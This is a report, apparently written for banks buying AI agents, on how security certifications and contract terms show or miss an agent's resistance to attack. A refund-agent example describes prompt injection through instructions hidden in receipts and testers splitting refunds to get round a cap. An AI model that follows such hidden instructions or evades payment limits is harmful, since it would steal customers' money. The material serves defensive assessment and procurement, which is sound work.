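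Earlier guidance concentrated on known software flaws, but these rules define vulnerabilities much more broadly. A prompt injection that makes an agent leak data seems to qualify. But the rules don't explain how to test for prompt injection, and an ordinary vulnerability scanner won't find it.

### The redesign of FedRAMP and its treatment of AI

FedRAMP released a consolidated set of rules in June 2026. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and applications for new Rev5 certificates close on 11 June 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects Rev5 status to end by the end of 2028 (*Time for a Change*, 2026). Its replacement, 20x, is still very new. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certificate in Class C on 2 November 2026.

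Under the redesign, assessors no longer write a separate report or recommend for or against certification when FedRAMP itself makes the decision, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. They give their findings to the provider, which includes them in its own records and must not change their meaning. This should keep the evidence more current than a yearly PDF, but agencies no longer get a document with the assessor's overall opinion. Agencies that sponsor a service through the older route can still ask for a traditional report.

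Since August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) has given chatbots for routine use by federal workers faster access to the programme. Providers had to offer features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, show demand from at least five large agencies and be able to qualify within two months. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first on the priority list. The criteria did not require adversarial testing of the model, so a place on the list was not evidence that a chatbot resisted jailbreaks.

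A FedRAMP certificate is still relevant to an AI purchase because it gives outside evidence about logins, encryption, patching and the separation of customers' data, all of which an attacker might target instead of the model. Since November 2026, the public marketplace has also listed the third-party resources that a service uses and shown which of those are certified. A bank can use the marketplace for free, even though it isn't a federal agency, to see which other companies its vendor depends on.

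### Payment cards, CREST and CHECK

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires internal and external penetration tests every year and after a significant change, according to the summary in The Art of Service's *FedRAMP High CA-8*. Companies must also repair exploitable weaknesses and test again. Testers can be a company's own staff if they are qualified and independent of the people who run the systems.

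CREST and CHECK set requirements for testers rather than products. CREST is a non-profit body that accredits testing companies and examines individual testers. CHECK is the British government's scheme for testing public-sector and other critical systems, and its testers need recognised qualifications and security clearance. Neither scheme specifies how often a customer should order a test.

A bank could combine the two approaches by requiring qualified people to run a test every year and after each significant change. It would still have to ask about AI separately, because a card-data test may not include the AI agent and the testers may never have attacked one.

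### What happens when the product changes

All these schemes need a rule for how long old evidence remains valid after an update. The last column uses the example of a vendor that replaces the language model in its refund agent.

| Scheme | Rule for a changed product | Effect of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria and EUCC | The certificate covers the evaluated version. The vendor analyses the effect of each change, and a major one needs a new evaluation | Probably a major change, if the model enforces any of the claims in the security target |
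| FedRAMP | The provider sorts the change into a category with its own notice period | Probably a notice after the change |
| PCI DSS | A new penetration test after a significant change | A new test only if the agent is within scope and the company considers the change significant |
| CREST and CHECK | None, because they qualify testers | No new test until the customer orders one |

Under Common Criteria, if a certified product undergoes a minor change, the certification body can extend the existing certificate after reviewing the vendor's analysis. EUCC also has a procedure for security patches, which lets a vendor fix a flaw and keep its certificate. EUCC can also require reassessment of an unchanged product, since attackers may have improved since the last assessment. In December, the European Commission (2025) revised the rules on keeping certificates up to date.

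FedRAMP has replaced permission with notification for significant changes. Under its older process, a provider and an agency discussed a significant change in advance, and anything beyond routine work needed a formal request and an assessor. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) defines three main categories of change. Providers don't announce *routine* changes, such as normal patches. They report *adaptive* changes within 10 business days after finishing them. For *transformative* changes, they give 30 business days' notice of the initial plans and 10 business days' notice of the final plans, then report again afterwards.

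FedRAMP lists adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, provided it doesn't expose federal data to new services. Adding an AI capability that uses federal data in a new way is transformative. These categories depend on where federal data goes and how it is used, which is sensible for privacy but works badly for resistance to attack. A new model could leave the data in the same place and still follow instructions in receipts that the old one ignored. The customer might not learn of the change until the agent had been paying refunds with the new model for two weeks.

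Engineers can limit retesting of versioned software by comparing the old and new code, showing that a component such as the payment module is untouched, and concentrating on what changed. That method fails for a retrained model, because retraining can alter millions of parameters at once and leave no untouched part to exclude from retesting. A small change to the agent's written instructions can also matter, though a vendor might treat it as routine. When the vendor rents its model from a developer, the model may change before the vendor has prepared any analysis.

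A full evaluation often takes many months, so if an agent is updated frequently, the tested version could be retired before its certificate is issued. Shortening the evaluation would help, but the laboratory would have to do less work or automate more of it.

When Common Criteria evaluators assess a product built from parts, they revisit weaknesses that earlier evaluators dismissed as impossible to exploit and check whether the reasons still hold. For example, a model's evaluators might have dismissed its tendency to follow instructions in documents because the chat version had no tools. That reason no longer holds once a vendor connects the model to a refund tool. Anyone who reuses a model developer's red-team results for a new agent should do the same check.

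The bank's most practical approach is probably to separate the parts that change slowly from the model. A payment system that rejects any refund above £100 without staff approval is ordinary software with a precise rule, and a Common Criteria laboratory could evaluate it well. The vendor could then change the model without invalidating that evidence, as long as the model could not bypass the payment system. The bank would still need to repeat its adversarial tests for everything the payment limit doesn't prevent, such as disclosing balances.

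### Do certified products resist attack better?

Certification has sometimes missed serious flaws. In 2017, researchers found that a code library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Anyone who knew a device's public key could calculate its private key, at an estimated cost of tens of thousands of dollars for a common key length. The library was in chips that had passed Common Criteria evaluations, and the flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. CEM:2022 excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from the vulnerability analysis, so the analysis may miss some flaws of this kind.

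In 2024, the security company NinjaLab showed that a second flaw in Infineon's software let an attacker copy the secret key from a YubiKey, a popular device for logging in, by measuring its electromagnetic signals. NinjaLab reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The attacker needed physical access to the device, expert skills and roughly €10,000 of equipment. Most criminals could not meet those requirements, but high-level evaluations should find attacks of this kind.

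Cloud security certification also has a mixed record. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the US State and Commerce departments, although the email service had FedRAMP authorisation.

These cases show that skilled evaluators can miss the same flaw many times, perhaps because they use similar methods. Certification may still be useful, since the public doesn't hear about the flaws that laboratories find before a product goes on sale. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic matched Common Criteria certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities and found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The requirements may have helped, but vendors that accept demanding ones may also be more careful to begin with. Popular products also attract more researchers, so a product with few known vulnerabilities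 may have been examined less.

A fair test of certification would compare similar evaluated and unevaluated products under equal attack. Without such a test, a bank can reasonably treat a certificate as evidence that competent people looked for weaknesses, and as much weaker evidence that none remain. It should expect less from a certificate for an AI agent, because the methods for evaluating agents are still unsettled.

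### Extending the schemes to AI

The main American effort is a set of *control overlays* from NIST. Each overlay selects controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue and explains how to apply them to a particular kind of system. The series is to cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), published in January, NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and the predictive-AI volume by the end of June and to finish the series in 2027. The volume on agents, which the bank needs, comes last in the planned order.

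The overlays could give assessors specific things to check. The catalogue's control on penetration testing lets an organisation decide which parts of a system to test and how often. An overlay for agents could require the organisation to test with instructions hidden in documents and to repeat the test after a change of model. It is still unclear whether NIST will be that specific.

FedRAMP will have stopped accepting new Rev5 applications before NIST finishes the series of overlays, which build on the catalogue behind Rev5. FedRAMP could still bring the overlays into 20x, since it links many of its newer rules and indicators to controls in the same catalogue. But it would have to write them into its own rules first, because it has told assessors not to enforce any requirement that they can't find in writing on its website.

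## What do AI certificates show about resistance to attack?

The older schemes are slowly adapting to AI, but several organisations already sell certificates written for it. The refund agent's vendor might show the bank several of these certificates, which differ mainly in what the assessor examined.

| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | Must anyone attack the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
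| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | No |
| SOC 2 | The controls around a service | No |
| HITRUST's AI security certification | Security controls for an AI system | The vendor must arrange a security assessment, such as red teaming or a penetration test |
| STAR for AI | A company's controls for AI, sometimes only as the company describes them | Some controls concern attacks, but no outsider has to attack the product |
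| AIUC-1 | An agent's controls and its behaviour under attack | Yes, at least every three months |

### How the vendor manages its AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for *AI management systems*, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certified vendor has to assess the risks of its AI and the AI's effects on people, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. It also writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it has adopted from the standard's annex and explains why it left out the others.

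The certifier's auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. They expect the vendor to test its AI systems, but the vendor chooses the tests. If records show that staff ran the thousand ordinary refund queries its procedure requires before each release, the auditors have little reason to object that nobody tested whether an attacker could steal money. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, says the ISO standard doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work or how badly the agent fails when they don't.

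The certificate is still somewhat useful to a buyer concerned about attacks, because a vendor with a working management system is more likely to know which model version it is running and who approved the last change. The bank needs both facts for its test plan.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is a standard for the auditors themselves. BSI, the British standards body, calls it the first international standard for organisations that audit AI management systems. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, it covers impartiality, conflicts of interest, auditors' knowledge of AI and their use of outside experts. EVS's *Auditing AI management systems* explains that it supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Accreditation bodies such as ANAB check certifiers against these rules, so a buyer can find out who supervises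 the auditor. However, better auditors can't make up for a certification standard that doesn't require anyone to test the AI system by attacking it.

The vendor also decides what the certificate covers. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* describes how an organisation first defines its own management system and its roles in relation to AI. A vendor could truthfully display a certificate that covers only the team that makes its document-search product, and the bank could conclude nothing from it about the refund agent.

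### Controls around the service

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria always cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The result is a report, not a certificate, so the term "SOC 2 certified" is not strictly accurate.

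The SOC 2 criteria mention penetration testing as one way for a company to check its own controls, but don't require it. Many companies have a test done anyway, and it usually focuses on servers and accounts. A service could therefore have a clean SOC 2 report even if its AI agent follows instructions written in receipts.

Buyers of AI probably give too little attention to two parts of the report. One lists suppliers whose controls the auditor left out, and these may include the model developer. The other lists controls that customers must operate. For example, if the vendor assumes that a customer bank reviews unusual refunds, the auditor's opinion depends on the bank doing so.

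The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria, and comments are due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). Reports that reach buyers early in 2027 will almost certainly still use the current criteria.

HITRUST, whose certificates are common in American healthcare, comes closer to requiring an attack. Its AI security certification adds as many as 44 requirements to an ordinary HITRUST assessment. The vendor must assess the security of its AI system, for example by red teaming or a penetration test, before deployment and at least once a year. An outside assessor checks the evidence, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before deciding whether to certify. The vendor largely decides who does the testing and how much effort goes into it, so the hospital buying the patient chatbot should ask for the test report as well as the certificate.

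The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of more than 200 controls that includes penetration testing and defences against adversarial attacks. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) gives auditors procedures for checking those controls at companies that use AI services. The bank uses AI services, so an auditor could use this volume to examine the bank itself.

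The Alliance's public STAR registry lets anyone look up a vendor for free. A Level 1 entry contains the vendor's own answers to a questionnaire based on the matrix. Level 2 adds evidence from an outside body, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Buyers can use the registry to find contradictions between a vendor's answers and its documents. For example, if a vendor wrote that outsiders test its agent every year, a bank can ask for the latest report.

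### AIUC-1 and the test of the agent itself

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to certify individual agents. The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC sent to the FSB with its comments, has 51 active requirements: 8 on data and privacy, 10 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on harm to society. AIUC revises the standard every quarter and publishes the changes, so the bank should ask which release an auditor used.

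Six of the requirements call for third-party tests, which recur at least every three months. The tests cover harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's purpose, other risks specific to the product, invented facts, misuse of tools, and resistance to adversarial inputs.

Some protections that a bank might take for granted are optional. A vendor could get a refund agent certified without flagging high-risk outputs for human review, letting users pause or stop the agent, or documenting which controls are the vendor's job and which are the customer's.

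Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first firm to audit against the standard, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC and the vendor gather evidence and look for gaps.
2. AIUC works with the vendor to fill the gaps, which may mean new policies or technical changes.
3. AIUC attacks the agent, trying prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and other threats.
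4. The outside auditor evaluates the evidence and decides whether it conforms to the standard.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba says the auditor must examine production code, configuration and logs, which is much better than reading policies. It describes the attacks as "thousands of adversarial prompts", and publicity for the scheme has put the number above 5,000. That is a lot of testing, but the variety of attack ideas matters more than the number of prompts.

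The certificate lasts 12 months and applies to a specific system or product, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Fin, which holds the certificate, is a customer-service agent similar to the bank's refund agent. BlackLine, an accounting-software company, also holds one. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported in November that BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate. Since one company may sell several agents, the bank should check that the certificate names the same product as its contract.

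In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The combination makes sense because an attacker can target either the agent or the service around it. However, all the attack tests come from AIUC-1, so the bank should read that part as carefully as if it stood alone.

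### From a tool-call rule to a test

Two requirements are most directly relevant to stolen refunds. D003 requires the vendor to prevent the agent from making unauthorised tool calls, and D004 requires the vendor to have outside experts test whether the agent makes such calls. The middle columns of the table follow the standard, but the evidence for the refund agent is invented.

| Item | What AIUC-1 expects | What the vendor might show | What the bank should ask |
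|---|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Only approved tools, with checks on each request | A configuration that allows account look-ups and refunds | Do the checks include staff approval? |
| D003.2 | Limits on the rate and size of transactions | A cap of £500 per refund | Does the cap apply to the whole order? |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls, with monitoring | A log of every refund | Who receives an alarm, and how soon? |
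| D003.4, optional | Human approval for sensitive actions | Staff approval above £100 | Did the vendor adopt this control? |
| D004.1 | A report on outside tests of tool calls | A quarterly test report | How many attempts went through receipts? |

The bank's most important rule, that staff approve any refund above £100, falls under the optional item. A vendor could leave it out and still satisfy D003 with a cap of £5,000, because the standard doesn't set an amount. That is reasonable for a standard that covers many kinds of agent, but the bank has to compare the vendor's limits with its own.

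Finding 3 shows how the D004 test can catch a gap that a configuration review might miss. The vendor's first repair, a limit on each refund, appears to meet D003.2, but testers got past it with several small refunds. An auditor might well have accepted the limit, and probably only someone trying to steal money would have noticed the gap.

The vendor partly determines whether AIUC's testers would try that attack. D004 requires testers to base the scope and methods on a *risk taxonomy*, a list of risks graded by severity. Under another requirement, the vendor writes that list to suit its own circumstances and tolerance for risk. If the list includes "refunds above the limit" but not "several refunds that add up to more than the limit", the testers may never look for the second, so the bank should read the list before the results.

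myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an online copy of this part of the standard, marks D004 as mandatory. Even so, D004 doesn't set a number of attempts, a length of conversation or the knowledge that the testers should have.

### The missing pass mark

Neither the July release nor the accounts from Schellman, Sensiba and BSI give the number of attacks that may succeed before an agent fails. If AIUC makes 5,000 attempts and 50 succeed, a bank that knows only that the agent is certified can't tell whether that result was a pass, a fail or a reason for more repairs. Under D004, the vendor should record its fixes and track how long they take, so some findings may still be open when the certificate is issued.

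Each assessment presumably has some criteria. AIUC's own refund example included them in the report, so the bank can ask for that page.

Fixed thresholds go out of date, but AIUC could update them when it revises its standard every three months. It could set a strict threshold for payments to strangers and a looser one for disclosing the agent's instructions, and state how hard the testers had to try. Buyers could then compare two certified agents, which they can't do now from the certificates alone.

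### Who accredits the auditors?

Sources disagree on who accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. *AIUC-1*, an anonymous guide on ai-era.pages.dev, names ANAB as the accreditation regime. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive and teacher, writes that AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

The firms' announcements support Zeltser. Schellman (2026) calls itself the first "authorized auditor" of AIUC-1 and mentions ANAB only in connection with ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* lists accreditations from ANAB and its Dutch and British counterparts, also for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC refers to "AIUC-1-accredited" auditors and lists them on its own website. None of the three names an outside accreditor for AIUC-1 work, so a buyer should assume that AIUC approves the auditors itself.

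The approval includes a *witness audit*, in which an assessor observes the firm at work. Sensiba had provisional status during its audit, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. Sensiba also lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind, so buyers now have several firms to ask about.

AIUC's approval of auditors differs from accreditation in the ISO/IEC sense, which comes from a third party. If an auditor became too lenient, AIUC would be responsible for removing it, but AIUC also wants vendors to find certification quick and attractive. An ANAB logo on the auditor's website doesn't change that, because ANAB has examined a different service.

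### Zeltser's and Korman's objections

Zeltser thinks buyers should treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls. His objections concern the vendor's choices and AIUC's incentives.

The vendor decides which agent to certify. Zeltser adds that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor also has discretion over which tools, data and uses the assessment covers. AIUC has since partly addressed this with its 2026 scoping guidance, which bases the applicable requirements on an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment. Its July letter to the FSB also proposed definitions of an agent and of the wider system around it, though as suggestions for the FSB's glossary. The guidance should make it harder to leave the refund tool out of an assessment of the refund agent. Schellman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest,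 but the guidance can't stop a vendor from certifying a harmless one and putting the logo on every page of its website.

The vendor also picks the auditor. Zeltser points out that auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged confidence in SOC reports. The Gujarat experiment supports this concern. But AIUC runs the technical tests whichever auditor the vendor hires, so the vendor can't pick a lenient attacker, which makes this part of the design better than ordinary vendor-paid red teaming.

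The third objection is about AIUC itself, which writes the standard, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zack Korman, whose argument Zeltser reports, sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous.

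AIUC's help with repairs makes the conflict of interest worse. As of April 2026, its staff helped vendors close gaps and then tested the result. ISO/IEC's rules for certification bodies forbid this combination because people tend to go easy on work they advised on. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. That protects the audit, but AIUC handles the attack tests.

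AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives AIUC a reason to test strictly, because it would directly bear losses on certified agents. If they're right, a lenient test would be expensive for the company that ran it, and combining the roles might even improve the testing.

The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that AIUC's exposure is commission on a partner insurer's policies, part of it *contingent commission*, which depends on how those policies perform. Mindgard competes with AIUC by selling AI security testing, but the point is important and AIUC could easily confirm or correct it. Suppose a vendor pays a £50,000 premium for £1 million of cover, and AIUC earns £7,500 for the sale plus £2,500 if claims stay low. A £1 million theft would cost the insurer £1 million, while AIUC would lose £2,500, some of its reputation and perhaps the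 insurer's goodwill. If AIUC carried a tenth of the risk, the same theft would cost it £100,000.

Earning commission also gives AIUC a reason to issue more certificates, since they let more vendors buy insurance. AIUC could therefore earn more by certifying a doubtful agent than by rejecting it, at least until claims came in. The partner insurer has a much stronger reason to insist on hard tests. A buyer would learn a lot from knowing whether that insurer has its own experts check AIUC's results.

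### What data would settle the argument?

The most obvious test would compare how often certified and uncertified agents suffer serious attacks, but it would take a long time. If 5% of uncertified agents suffered a serious attack each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need vendors to report attacks honestly, when vendors would prefer not to disclose them.

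Deliberately attacking the agents would give an answer much sooner. If a skilled team with no ties to AIUC could break 60% of uncertified agents and 30% of certified ones, testing about 40 of each would be enough to detect the difference. The agents would have to do similar work, and the team shouldn't know which were certified. Even then, certification might not explain the difference, because the vendors that apply may already be more careful, as with Common Criteria.

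AIUC could solve that problem with data it already collects. It could publish anonymous figures for all applicants, showing how often attacks succeeded before the vendor's repairs and how often new attacks succeeded afterwards, along with how many applicants failed or withdrew. If every applicant eventually passes, the certificate mostly shows that a vendor persisted, although the repairs along the way may have done a lot of good.

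If an insurer that earns nothing from certification gave certified agents a large discount, that would also be good evidence that they suffer fewer losses, because the insurer would have no other reason to favour them. Claims data would be better evidence, once enough policies have run for a few years.

Such figures have yet to be published. Critics have shown that AIUC has reasons to be lenient, but not that it has been. AIUC has described a promising method but hasn't shown that certified agents resist attack better than uncertified ones.

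### What to read before relying on a certificate

Under any of these schemes, the bank can learn more from a few pages of the supporting documents than from the logo.

| Document | What to read | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The scope, the statement of applicability and the name of the accreditation body | The scope doesn't include the product |
| SOC 2 report | The type and period, the exceptions, the excluded suppliers and the customer's own duties | The auditor left out the model developer |
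| HITRUST certificate | The AI system it names, and the security test behind it | The vendor has only HITRUST's general certificate |
| STAR entry | The level and the date | The vendor presents its own Level 1 answers as an outside audit |
| AIUC-1 report | The agent, tools, model versions and data, the optional controls, the pass criteria and the latest quarterly test | The scope just says "the agent" |

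Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A vendor that changes its model the day after a test could run the new one for almost three months before AIUC tests it.

Zeltser also suggests checking the evidence behind the safety and society requirements, where he says documents alone can be enough. This is true of the two society requirements, which let a vendor "implement or document" its guardrails against helping with cyberattacks or catastrophic weapons. It is less true of the safety requirements in the July release, three of which call for outside tests.

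For the refund agent, the AIUC-1 tool-call report would be more useful than all the other documents combined, because it is the only one that must be based on an attempt to misuse the agent's tools. The bank can compare it with its own test plan and cross off what AIUC has covered, but it should expect plenty to remain. AIUC told the FSB that certificates for providers don't show whether a particular use is properly configured and controlled at a financial institution. AIUC may have attacked the vendor's standard version with a £50 cap, while the bank plans to raise the cap to £500 and connect the agent to ten years of customer records. The bank's own testers should start with those two changes.

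## What evidence can a buyer put into the contract, and how long does it last?

The bank has the most influence over its vendor before signing the contract. Afterwards, the vendor has to hand over only what the contract requires, and the test results the bank relied on start to go out of date. So the contract should specify what evidence the bank will receive and which changes will require new tests.

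### Matching the evidence to the harm

Suppose the bank is buying a drafting aid that helps staff write letters, a chatbot that advises customers on savings and loans, and the refund agent. A full red-team report on all three would waste money. The bank can sort them by the worst result an attacker could cause with complete control of each. The figures in the table are examples.

| | Drafting aid | Advice chatbot | Refund agent |
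|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely result | Staff send a misleading letter, or the aid leaks text they pasted in | Many customers act on bad advice | Thieves take money or other customers' data |
| Documents | System boundary, data-handling terms and a summary of the vendor's tests | Full red-team report, with the judge's measured errors | Full report, sampled logs, retests, permissions and remaining risks |
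| Tests | A day of attacks, including documents with hidden instructions | 300 attempts at each serious harm, many in long conversations | The whole test plan, on the bank's own configuration |
| Tester | The vendor, with a check by the bank's staff | The vendor, with an outside firm repeating a sample and adding its own attacks | An outside firm that the bank chooses |
| Evidence expires | After 12 months | After 12 months, with a short test halfway | After 12 months, with a short test every quarter |

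GFMA told the FSB that low-risk internal tools should need less documentation and validation than tools that affect customers, which supports light demands on the drafting aid. AIUC suggests considering outside assessment when a firm lacks the skill, independence or access to judge a system itself, or when the system has substantial autonomy or affects customers. The chatbot affects customers, so an outsider does part of the assessment.

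A product can also move up a level after purchase. If someone connects the drafting aid to the bank's mail server so it can send letters without review, the bank needs much better evidence than it did for a tool that only produced drafts.

The vendor built the refund agent on another company's model, so the evidence about the agent is split among the model's developer, the vendor and the bank. The developer has the model's test results and retirement date. The vendor has the agent's instructions, tools and filters, and should test the assembled product. The bank knows which permissions and customer records it has connected. Because the bank has a contract only with the vendor, that contract should require the vendor to obtain the developer's evidence or state in writing what the developer refused to provide. The developer's published report is probably enough for the drafting aid. Good tests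 of the assembled refund agent can make up for much of what the developer withholds.

### Access to reports and permission to attack

The bank can base its contract on published clauses. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template for public bodies, though the Commission calls it a working document and not its official position. Private buyers can adapt it clause by clause, according to Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) has a clause for federal purchases of products built on language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking, and overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The bank should ask that its contract also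 override the vendor's online terms, because those terms may forbid tests that the contract allows.

The European template gives buyers strong access to reports. The supplier tests the system against thresholds set beforehand, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. The supplier then hands over the documentation, including test logs and signed reports, and keeps it up to date.

The template is weaker on what the system must withstand. It requires an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity, and leaves the buyer to list the measures in an annex. The annex mentions poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but doesn't name prompt injection. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticizes the revision for leaving this article essentially unchanged. A buyer that adds nothing to the annex could end up in a dispute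 with its vendor over what "appropriate" means. The bank can avoid that by attaching its test plan.

A light version covers systems that aren't high-risk, which would probably include the refund agent. Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, noted that an earlier edition of the light version had no default terms on corrective action or audit, although it would cover most public purchases. The bank should start from the full version, whatever the agent's legal category.

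*Audit rights* in the full version let the buyer, or an independent auditor it hires, examine the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. This discourages pointless audits without shielding a supplier that has broken its promises. The clause describes documents, interviews and site visits but not adversarial testing, so the bank needs a separate right to test.

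GSA's clause lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its users receive it, and requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide the tools (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). An automated attacker such as Shade might count as a benchmark, but a person improvising in the chat might not, so the bank's contract should name both kinds of testing.

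The testers may also need the model developer's permission, because their attacks could break the developer's terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy on Databricks' website, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI's services agreement also forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a jailbreak test attempts. If the developer detects the tests, it might suspend the vendor's account and stop the agent for all of the vendor's customers. The word "unsolicited" seems to allow tests the developer has agreed to, so the vendor should get written permission that names the testers, accounts and dates.

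Cloud companies can be less strict about tests of customers' own systems. Microsoft lets Azure customers test resources they own without notifying it, provided they follow its rules. Outside testers need written authorisation from the resource's owner. If the agent runs in the vendor's Azure account, the vendor is the owner, so the bank can't authorise the test alone. Permission to attack the vendor's servers may also not cover jailbreaks of a model that belongs to someone else.

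### Notice of changes and control over versions

GSA's contractors must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the model perform worse, answer less truthfully or lose some of its safeguards. As Zava points out, this timing doesn't give the government advance warning. The notice describes the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative effects the contractor found.

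A vendor that never attacks its new version won't find out whether its resistance to attack has weakened, so it will have nothing to report. The European template has the same flaw, because it defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's purpose. Nobody knows whether a new model resists hidden instructions as well as the old one until someone tries them. The contract should therefore require notice before any change to a listed component takes effect, whether or not the vendor thinks the change matters.

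*Version pinning* lets the bank keep a named version until it accepts another. GSA's clause instead requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to give the buyer access to both the old and new models before a replacement, for at least 30 calendar days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. The bank should specify that a new underlying model always counts as major, or the vendor could shorten the overlap by calling it minor.

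When a developer retires a model, the vendor can't keep it. GSA's contractor then only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire 61 days later, on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals testing tools to shut down on the same day, so a buyer that relied on both would have had to replace its model and its test set-up at the same time.

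### Repairs, incidents, suspension and exit

Standard terms on repairs are usually vague. OpenAI's *Security Measures* promise a penetration test at least once a year, with repairs as soon as possible on a timetable that suits the risk. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* require its subcontractors to document their decisions about risks and track repairs within reasonable timeframes. Under the European template, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline in its audit report, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. For the refund agent, the bank could require the vendor to contain a critical weakness within 24 hours, repair it within ten working days, and pay the original testers to attack it again.

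GSA's contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. A successful attack may not violate anything the vendor promised, so the bank should define an incident as any confirmed attack that causes a critical harm. It should also ask about incidents at other customers, because a thief's receipt that works on another bank's copy of the agent will probably work on its own copy the same day.

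The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor resolved the performance issues. The bank should have the right to switch off a single tool or the whole product, and to stop paying for whatever it switches off. It could then stop the agent from issuing refunds but let it keep answering questions.

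When the contract ends, GSA requires the contractor to delete the government's data permanently and document the deletion. This includes copies that buyers often forget, such as search indexes and models the contractor fine-tuned on the data. The European template also requires the supplier to hand over the system's logs. The bank should add the right to keep the red team's transcripts and use them to test the next vendor's agent, since they may be its best collection of attacks on its refund process.

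### Which changes make old evidence doubtful?

A *material change* is a change to the system or its use large enough to cast doubt on earlier test evidence. AIUC gave the FSB a long list of triggers, including changes to models, prompts, tools, permissions, memory, monitoring and hosting, and new threats and incidents. The bank can attach such a list to its contract as a schedule.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
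|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces the language model | The full test plan, starting with attacks that worked before |
| Prompt | A new instruction tells the agent to be generous about late deliveries | Old attacks, new ones that exploit the instruction, and genuine requests |
| Tool | The agent can now change a customer's email address | Full attempts at the new harm, and at combining it with a refund |
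| Permission | The approval threshold rises from £100 to £500 | A check that the payment system enforces the new limit, and attempts to exceed it |
| Data source | The agent starts reading customers' emails | Hidden instructions in emails, aimed at every critical harm |
| Filter | The vendor loosens a filter that has been rejecting honest receipts | Old attacks, and new ones by testers who know the new setting |
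| Use | The bank offers the agent in Polish | The main attacks and genuine requests, in Polish |
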